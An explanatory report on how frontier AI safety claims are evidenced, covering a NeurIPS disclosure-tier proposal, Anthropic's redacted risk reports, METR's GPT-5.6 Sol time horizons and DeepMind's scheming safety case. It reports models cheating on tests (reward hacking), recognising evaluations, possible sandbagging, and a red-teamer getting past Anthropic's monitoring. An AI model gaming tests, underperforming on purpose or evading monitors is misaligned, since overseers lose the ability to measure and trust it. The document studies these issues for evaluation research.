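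The criticism may not change anything. When a reader asked Stein-Perlman what followed from his post, he said he didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If he's right, better reports would mainly help people outside the companies. STREAM doesn't let those people make a developer raise its standards, and scoring a report doesn't show whether its contents are true.

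## Making claims when the evidence cannot be published

STREAM lets a developer withhold a dangerous detail if an independent body has vouched for it, but it has no rule for how to treat the developer's conclusion if no outsider sees the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues, the Oxford team that separates descriptive from normative claims, think the developer should then have to make a weaker claim. In their May 2026 position paper, they ask NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to require this of the papers it publishes. The requirement would apply only if the conference adopted it.

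### Why the biggest claims have the thinnest public evidence

In most of machine learning, the team argues, researchers face more pressure to publish their code and data when a result matters more. In frontier AI safety, it thinks the opposite often happens, and it calls this an "evidential inversion". It ranks five kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | How much depends on it | What outsiders usually get |
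|---|---|---|
| Standard image-recognition result | Low to moderate | Code, trained model and fixed test set |
| General-knowledge score | Moderate | Often the questions |
| Refusal rate on a safety benchmark | High | A summary figure |
| Red-team finding about help with weapons | Very high | Some prose, but no protocol |
| Overall conclusion about risk in a model card | Can shape regulation | No method they can trace |

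The pattern is plausible, but the ranking is a judgement rather than a count of published claims. It draws partly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies, not individual claims. Secrecy explains only part of the gap. An overall conclusion about risk combines many tests with much judgement, so nobody could rerun it like an image-recognition test, even if the developer published everything.

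### What authors would have to submit

The rules would apply to safety claims about models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the EU's threshold for "systemic risk") or 10²⁶ (California's threshold). They would also apply to claims about smaller models if the paper reports a test of certain dangerous abilities.

Authors would start with a claim inventory, a list of every safety claim in the paper. For each one, they would name the materials that someone would need to evaluate it, such as the prompts and grading instructions. They would also write a scope statement covering:

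- the version of the model they tested, which could be a copy saved during training, a launch candidate, a version with relaxed refusals or the finished product;
- the environment, such as an offline test or live use;
- the other parts of the system that were running, such as filters, monitoring or human review;
- the uncertainties, including grading errors, evaluation awareness and differences between the test and real use.

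Finally, they would assign each claim to a tier according to who can see the evidence.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication creates no serious extra risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
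| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim, and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

Under the central rule, authors may mention a claim in the restricted tier, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that a company was right to release it. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. They think NeurIPS shouldn't accept a paper as an empirical safety paper if its main result depends on restricted evidence. Reviewers could also dispute the tier, since authors might choose secrecy to save themselves work.

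### Three claims about one model

The proposal includes an invented paper about an invented model, Frontier-7B. According to its title, refusal training reduces the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to below a critical threshold. The authors make three claims, one in each tier. The table contrasts the wording they might like with wording that the rules would allow. (The evidence and tiers come from the proposal, and the wording is only an illustration.)

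| Tier | Tempting wording | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training keeps the model below the danger threshold. | A version with relaxed refusals did not cross the threshold in an offline test of 2,400 prompts. A confidential panel found the evidence adequate. We did not test the model as an agent, check whether it recognised the test or allow for grading errors. |
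| Public | The model now resists requests for help with weapons. | Training raised refusals on a public set of CBRN prompts from 71% to 94%, a gain of 23 points (95% interval 19.4–26.7). |
| Restricted | Ninety days of use have confirmed that release was safe. | Our monitoring over 90 days suggested no escalation of incidents. Outsiders have not reviewed the data, and we do not offer this as a reason for release. |

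The controlled claim is the important one. In the example, the panel gets all the prompts, the grading rules and the score for each prompt. It finds that the language model used as a judge disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 grades are in doubt. Whether this matters depends on how close the tested model came to the threshold. The public summary doesn't reveal that, so readers have to trust the panel.

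The scope statement also shows a mismatch between the tests and the title, which the panel doesn't mention. The model was tested with relaxed refusals and with its safeguards off. The results can be evidence that the model lacks an ability, but they are hardly evidence that refusal training works, as the title claims. The paper would need a comparison of results with and without the training, or a different title.

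Anyone can rerun the test behind the public claim, but it may be the least useful of the three tests for deciding whether to release the model. A determined attacker would rephrase a refused request, and the public prompts don't test how the model would respond. The tiers indicate how well outsiders can check a claim, so the "Publicly Reproducible" label that the team wants NeurIPS to put on such papers could easily make a weak test look strong.

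If the authors couldn't show the 2,400 prompts even to the panel, they could write that they had run a restricted test. They would have to leave out the paper's main result, that the model had stayed below the threshold.

This could perversely reward developers for choosing less hazardous tests, because a test they can share might support a stronger public claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of CBRN uplift as an example of restricted evidence, and those are probably among the tests a regulator would most like to know about. Reviewers with government security clearance could reduce this problem, because they could examine some of the evidence that is too secret for other outsiders to see.

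The rule also applies to warnings, so restricted evidence can't support a claim that a model has crossed a threshold. That seems too strict, because a company usually has less reason to exaggerate its model's danger than its safety, and a false alarm is easier to correct than a false reassurance.

### What Anthropic publishes and what it withholds

Anthropic already has a system of partial disclosure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has required Risk Reports since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months. Anthropic may redact passages for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees get the unredacted report.

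When Anthropic commissions a full outside review, it gives the reviewers everything except what it must withhold to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. It asks them to publish their assessment within 30 days, including whether the redactions were justified and whether any redactions affect their disagreements with the report. This process is close to the controlled tier, and in one way better, because the reviewers examine the company's whole argument about risk instead of individual claims.

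But the policy requires Anthropic to get such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. So Anthropic wouldn't need a review for a less capable model, even if outsiders couldn't assess the public report. Anthropic's redaction rules also don't require it to soften a conclusion when it hides some of the support.

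The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also demand a review. Anthropic (2026) gave it that power in April. The Trust had not used the power when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the August Risk Report. The article lists a redacted incident among the unresolved matters.

Anthropic redacted parts of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected customers could use at first. Anthropic concludes that the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Footnotes mark the cuts in passages on training, on the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and on monitoring. Most of the footnotes give intellectual property as the reason, but one, in a passage about situations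 in which the monitoring might miss an attack, gives public safety.

Inside Anthropic, other AI models monitor Mythos Preview's work for dangerous actions. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past this system. It caught most of the attacks but almost none that used the best human strategy, and Anthropic already knew of more serious weaknesses than those METR found. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit these weaknesses without being told about them, partly because the model didn't mention them when asked to guess. The company withheld the details to keep them out of the training data of later models.

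That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers can't judge how hard the weaknesses would be to find, so they can't fully check an argument that supports the "very low" rating. The NeurIPS proposal would put this evidence in the controlled tier, with an outside panel's verdict accompanying the claim. Anthropic wrote only that some external reviewers would get the redacted text.

The public version does include some embarrassing facts that readers can use to argue against Anthropic's conclusion. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error let the program that assigned rewards see the model's private reasoning, which may have taught the model to hide things. Anthropic's alignment audit also failed to detect a model that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave, although the company's monitoring did catch the misbehaviour. It's harder for readers to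 use an appendix that is listed in the contents of Anthropic's February Risk Report only as "[Appendix redacted]".

Outside reviewers have had fuller access to some of Anthropic's other reports. METR (2026) read the unredacted report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions as well as the argument. METR also reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that the section doesn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objects to the sample size, questions and framing of a survey about how people used the model, and thinks the results provide little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had seen non-public material, so the main problem was weak evidence rather than secrecy. Readers told only that outsiders had seen the evidence would not have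 learned that it was weak.

Preparing evidence for outsiders can also help the company. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth cybersecurity incident. But most of what the public knows still comes from the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting.

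### Could a conference enforce this?

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to phase in their proposal over three years. In the first year, authors would complete the inventory and scope statement, and ordinary reviewers would check that both were present and coherent. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine confidential evidence for at most five papers. Labels and penalties would follow in the third year.

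The team estimates that the panel would need 40–60 hours per paper, or roughly 6–12 hours for each member. That might be enough to read the grading rules and a sample of the answers, but probably not to repeat a difficult test. The METR staff member spent three weeks examining Anthropic's monitoring alone. The proposed label for the controlled tier, "Confidentially Reviewed", would mean that a few experts had found the evidence adequate, but readers might well take it to mean more.

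The team admits that there are few qualified reviewers and that some have ties to the companies. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had written with the authors in the past five years, or had a funding relationship with the authors' organisation in the past two. But NeurIPS reviews papers anonymously, and the panel isn't supposed to know who the authors are, so the institution hosting the secret material would have to check for conflicts. The proposal is also inconsistent about who can serve. In the main text, only academics and staff of government AI institutes are eligible, while an appendix adds groups such as METR if no single developer provides most of their funding. A group could meet that condition even if three developers together provided all of its funding.

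To reduce the risk of leaks, panel members would work in the host's secure environment and keep no copies, and the host would log their access. Each additional reader would still add some risk, so for a few of the most dangerous materials the safest choice may be to show them to nobody. The authors would then have to accept the weaker claim.

The largest difficulty is that companies can publish outside NeurIPS, and for most safety claims they already do. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published its conclusions about the risk from Mythos Preview in its own report. NeurIPS meets once a year and takes months to review a paper, so the review would usually end long after the model's release. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because they want the legitimacy of peer review. But their examples are training methods and benchmarks,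 not findings that a particular model was safe to release. If companies kept such findings out of NeurIPS, the new rules would mostly affect university researchers.

NeurIPS can still influence other conferences, three of which adopted the reproducibility checklist it introduced in 2019. Getting companies to change their model reports would be harder, but they could adopt the central rule without a conference's involvement. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have written that it judged the risk to be very low, that part of its argument depended on undisclosed weaknesses in its monitoring, and that external reviewers had not yet assessed the redacted text.

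## When one test gives several answers: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

Readers can be unsure what a test's results show even if the tester publishes them along with its method. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was, all from the same test runs. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest. The estimates differed only in how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

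### What a time horizon measures

METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of each task is the geometric mean of their successful times, though for some tasks METR has to rely on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

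p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is small, the curve is nearly flat, and a slight difference in the results can change h a lot.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

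The method works worst for very capable models, because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. By February, METR (2026) considered the larger set nearly saturated. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. An earlier forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, criticized the older set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the leading models of 2025 were passing through.

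### Three estimates from the same runs

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In its June report, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimates were:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
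|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots.

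An invented example shows how the estimates can get so far apart. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Length of task | Solved within the rules | Failed | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Fitting the curve to these results gives a horizon of about 7 hours if cheating counts as failure, 15 hours if the cheating runs are discarded, and 84 hours if cheating counts as success. Under the last rule, the agent succeeds eight times out of ten at every length from four hours up, so the curve is nearly flat and doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. If just one of the six cheating runs at 16 hours had been an ordinary failure, the 84-hour estimate would drop to 38 hours and the 7-hour estimate wouldn't change.

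None of the rules measures what the agent could have done without cheating. Counting runs with cheating as failures probably underestimates the agent's skill, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes probably overestimates it. Discarding them makes the agent look better than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

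A customer who wants work done within the rules could reasonably use the lowest estimate. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, METR's usual rule has the odd side effect of making a model that cheats more look less capable.

Cheating had affected METR's results before. GPT-5.4 seemed to have a horizon of roughly 13 hours until reviewers found that some of its successes came from cheating, which lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. That was a large correction, but the result was still usable. METR's policy is to add a public model to its chart once it has an estimate it considers reliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last update in the chart's log as of 6 October 2026 was from 8 May, so GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently not been added by then.

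The amount of cheating also depends on the test. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in 15%. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence the rate. A developer therefore can't treat a cheating rate from one set of tasks as a fixed property of the model.

### What METR concluded anyway

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that it was below "Critical", the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research work.

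That judgement seems sensible, but it is much less direct than a measurement. METR's report doesn't list the scores, so readers can't check how well they support the judgement. The trend makes a sudden jump unlikely but doesn't rule one out for a particular model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has more evidence that readers can examine. OpenAI ran five tests of AI research work. One used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. In another test, it had five hours and one powerful chip to improve a small model's score on a benchmark, and it often relied on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below "High", the threshold just below Critical. METR's conclusion was only about Critical, so it doesn't confirm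 OpenAI's stronger claim.

OpenAI's summary of METR's work reports the unusual rate of cheating and METR's view that the result wasn't robust. It links to the full report but leaves out all three estimates. It also attributes METR's conclusion about AI research partly to reports of incidents inside OpenAI, but METR had used those incidents mainly to assess whether OpenAI would notice if a model were dangerously misaligned.

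METR found the incidents reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI caught it and told METR, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies. But METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think an ordinary test before release could determine whether models had improved or learned to hide their misbehavior, since that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

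OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. It still warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while evaluation awareness can make it look better behaved, or less capable if it does badly on purpose (sandbagging). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, states that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did at the time of the previous edition, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that some models can change their behaviour accordingly.

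Testers usually look for awareness in a model's written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception and sabotage, reported with OpenAI that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. OpenAI's publications give several newer figures:

| Model | Tester | Test | Samples showing awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo | Sandbagging | 52% |
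| GPT-5.5 (a training checkpoint) | Apollo | Deception and sabotage | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | Deception and sabotage | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Sabotage of safety research | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | The same, with sabotage already under way | 9% |

The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol varies about fivefold depending on the test, so it means little without a description of the test. The drop from 43% to 16% is also ambiguous because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the newer model may be less aware that it is being tested, or may just show its awareness less. Transformer finds low visible awareness unnerving in a model that also cheats so much.

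*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models can tell records of tests from records of real use, and its results show that these comparisons are sensitive to how they are set up. The choice of which model generated the real-use records accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change how the models ranked. Questions that worked well for detecting awareness in one model did little better than chance on others.

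Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In Apollo's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might block its release, and it answered correctly anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy didn't drop either when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer wrongly. In about 70% of samples from another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test was for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

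There is some evidence on the other side. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots on hazardous tasks, found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model kept acting and getting feedback. Most of these signs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed suspicion, compared with 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked the most like tests. In one episode, a model guessed that it was in a test and that refusing might be the correct response, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

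The size of the distortion depends on how common awareness is. Suppose awareness caused a model's unsafe rate to fall from 39% to 24%. If the model were aware in 6% of episodes, the test would show an unsafe rate of about 38%, which is hardly misleading. If it were aware in 50%, the test would show about 32%. These estimates count only the awareness that testers can see, so the true distortion could be larger.

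OpenAI's main alternative is to make tests look more like real use. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model and has the new one write the next reply, a method it calls deployment simulation. It then looks for "metagaming", or reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did this in the simulations, but did it much more in some ordinary tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks.

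Coding work is harder to simulate because OpenAI also has to imitate the tools a model uses. When OpenAI showed a model pairs of real and simulated records, the model mistook the simulated record for the real one 42% of the time, close to the 50% that perfect imitation would give. The simulations also help find problems. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 simulated tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

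### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

A month before METR's report, OpenAI published its own advice on testing agents, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in what counts as a fair test because these testers assess its models. The playbook's first piece of advice is to choose the test setup according to the claim. Much of this advice concerns the harness, OpenAI's word for an agent's scaffold.

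- To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest credible harness and a realistic budget. In one AISI cyber test, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores that are still rising at the largest budget are only a lower bound.
- To compare models, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use one harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR's time horizons are OpenAI's example.
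- To test safeguards, testers should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could credibly mount, within a stated budget.

OpenAI then lists five problems that testers should look for each time. For cheating, which it calls reward hacking, testers should report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. For refusals, they should report how many samples were affected. To avoid contamination, where a model already knows or can look up the answers, they should prefer private or new tasks. They should also check for broken tasks, such as those with missing files or a wrong answer key. For sandbagging, the last problem, OpenAI gives testers access to reasoning traces where they need them.

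Finally, OpenAI names six things that standards should require a report to include, subject to security and confidentiality. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was a short public summary, and it covers them unevenly:

| OpenAI's item | What it includes | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares models, estimates maximum ability or tests safeguards | A time horizon, and a judgement about automated research |
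| Content | Enough about the tasks to show which skills they test | Names the set of tasks, which METR describes elsewhere |
| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Names two versions of the model and the harness, but not the reasoning setting |
| Budget | Steps, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Not given |
| Elicitation | How testers drew out the result, and how well the test reflects the claim | Mentions OpenAI's setup guide, and that prompts may affect cheating |
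| Validity checks | How testers looked for problems, and how these affected the score | Defines cheating and gives the estimate under each rule |

METR did best on the item that mattered most for this result, because it reported all three estimates. Readers given only one could not have told how much it depended on the scoring rule. OpenAI's system card, published six weeks after the advice, omitted this information.

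Some of the advice goes against OpenAI's short-term interests, since stronger elicitation makes its models look more dangerous. Other parts are more convenient for the company. OpenAI wants testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because many users will rely on it. That is reasonable for judging the product, but an attacker may use something else. The advice also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment or other propensities, including a model's tendency to cheat, as opposed to the effect of cheating on its scores.

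### What a report on such a test should include

Testers should choose and publish a scoring rule before they see the results, just as STREAM asks developers to decide in advance how to interpret them. METR already had such a rule. If a developer could choose the rule afterwards, it could report every run accurately and still pick 11.3 hours to argue that its model was safe, or 270 hours to impress customers.

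The report should also give the number of runs in which the testers found cheating, how long those tasks were, and how reviewers decided the doubtful cases. Length matters because a few disputed runs on the longest tasks can affect the estimate more than many on short tasks, as in the invented example. Testers who find only a little cheating could show in a sentence that it doesn't change the estimate.

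A percentage for evaluation awareness is of little use unless the report explains how the testers looked for it and whether they saw the model's full reasoning. AISI, for example, had the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the older models, so it advises caution in comparisons that rely on reasoning. A low rate shouldn't count as proof that the model was unaware of being tested. Testers should also report results separately for samples with and without signs of awareness, as *SayDo* does.

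Evaluators should report the result under each reasonable scoring rule, with its uncertainty, next to the headline number. A claim that a model lacks an ability should hold even at the high end of the range these results cover. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the high end was far beyond what METR's tasks can measure, so the time horizon couldn't support such a claim. METR was right to rely on other evidence, but anyone checking its conclusion would need to see OpenAI's benchmark scores.

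## Requiring a written safety argument that outsiders can challenge

Readers who doubted METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol had little they could use to challenge it. A safety case makes a challenge easier because its author writes out every step from the evidence to the conclusion, so a critic can point to the step that fails.

### What goes into a safety case

Written safety arguments, known as safety cases, come from safety-critical industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to deployment in one context, so a developer may need a new case when the same model's use changes.

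Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from an earlier section, wants its support staff to draft replies to customers with Teal 2. Its safety case might contain these parts:

| Part | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | When support staff use Teal 2 to draft replies, no customer will receive another customer's data. |
| Sub-claims | The model can open only the record of the customer it is answering. A member of staff checks every draft before sending it. |
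| Evidence | Outside testers tried to open other records and failed. In a trial, staff caught 19 of 20 planted mistakes. |
| Assumption | Staff read as carefully on a busy day as they did in the trial. |
| When the case lapses | Larkfield lets the model send replies itself, gives it a new tool or replaces it with a newer model. |

The top-level claim names a system, a use and a harm, because nobody could check a claim that Teal 2 is simply "safe". Each sub-claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence supports it. For example, the 19 planted mistakes support Larkfield's claim only if real mistakes are about as easy to spot as the planted ones. Safety engineers call a doubt that could invalidate a step in the argument a "defeater". Larkfield has to answer each defeater or explain how much risk it leaves and why that risk is acceptable.

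### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims against its developers. Showing that a model has no such aims is hard, so DeepMind argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm, whatever its aims were. The two abilities are stealth (getting around oversight unnoticed) and situational awareness (a model's understanding of what it is and how its developer is using it).

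The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.
2. Under similar oversight, a misaligned model would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
3. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show either ability.
4. The model therefore lacks at least one of them, and could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

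Since severe harm would take both abilities, DeepMind needs to be right about the absence of only one. This gives it a margin for error, but the margin shrinks if the same cause could make it wrong about both. If it had a 10% chance of being wrong about each, and the two errors were independent, it would be wrong about both 1% of the time. But a model that sandbagged, or failed on purpose, might do so on both sets of tests. If sandbagging accounted for half of each 10%, the chance of being wrong about both would be at least 5%. The margin disappears entirely if a model can do severe harm without much stealth, because step 2 is then false.

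### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and for some it was their first work on safety cases. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

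Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic of every step, read the sources that DeepMind cited, and worked out ways the model could cause severe harm. It also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. The reviewers followed a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires resolving every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield helped devise both the method and its drafting rules, so the complaints that DeepMind broke those rules probably deserve less weight than the substantive objections.

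Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and for releasing its tests. They still couldn't answer several basic questions:

| What reviewers need to know | What they found |
|---|---|
| Which decision the case supports | The model card cites the case, but it may have been a research exercise rather than a basis for release |
| Which harm it rules out | "Severe harm", with no threshold. DeepMind's diagram covers severe harm of any kind, while the text mostly discusses harm through scheming |
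| What the system is | No statement of whether the claim covers the bare model or also its tools, memory and scaffold |
| Where people will use it | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google |
| How long the case holds | For "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit |
| Why the evidence supports the claim | Detailed descriptions of the tests, but thin support for the link to real use |
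| Which doubts remain | A list of doubts, with no estimate of their size and no explanation of why they are acceptable |

They want developers to give reviewers all of this, along with the hazard analysis and the developer's own view of the weakest parts of the case. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. This is close to the controlled tier in the NeurIPS proposal, except that reviewers would also see where the secret evidence fits in the argument.

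The possible harm depends heavily on what "internal deployment" means. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. If staff across the company used the model, a harmful change could reach billions of people. Carmakers base the rigor of their safety work on how severe a harm would be, how often the hazard could arise and whether anyone could control it. By those criteria, the reviewers think DeepMind's claim needs very strong support.

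### Does severe harm require stealth?

The review's most damaging criticism is of step 2. DeepMind labelled its support for the comparison with employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph that they regard as an intuitive analogy. A model also differs from an employee in important ways. It works faster and can produce more than people can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once.

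The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone at the company hiding anything.

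Knight Capital is a weak example because it falls below the team's own threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, while CrowdStrike meets it. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that a model trying to cause such a failure would have to make its change look innocent. That would take some stealth, but there is little reason to think it would take as much as the most skilled humans have. So the CrowdStrike case seems to undermine step 2, at least if the model can change software that millions of people depend on.

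### How much the failed tests prove

To judge step 3, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without top human-level stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it 5%. Failure is then 19 times as likely for the model that lacks the ability, so someone who started at even odds and saw the model fail should be 95% confident that it lacks the ability. If a capable model would fail 40% of the time, because the tasks are unlike its real work or because it is sandbagging, the ratio drops to about 2.4 and the confidence to 70%.

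These numbers are invented. Barrett and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought any would be highly subjective, and used verbal ratings instead. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Their ratings for situational awareness were the same. The reviewers who did this exercise found it a good way to think through the evidence, but said the ratings were not directly useful.

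In one of the counter-cases, the reviewers go further and argue that behavioural tests, however well designed, can't by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment. Such tests show only what the model does on particular tasks, while the claim is that it lacks an ability. The reviewers add that other safety-critical industries also expect evidence about the organisation, such as how it finds hazards and controls changes. That seems to describe those industries accurately. Given these objections, DeepMind could not have satisfied the reviewers by adding more tests of the same kind.

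### What happens as models improve

An inability argument works best for weak models. Once a model passes the tests, step 3 is false, and the developer needs a different argument, such as that oversight would catch the model or that it has no harmful aims. DeepMind's case also treats each ability as present or absent, though a model may have an ability only in part and succeed some of the time.

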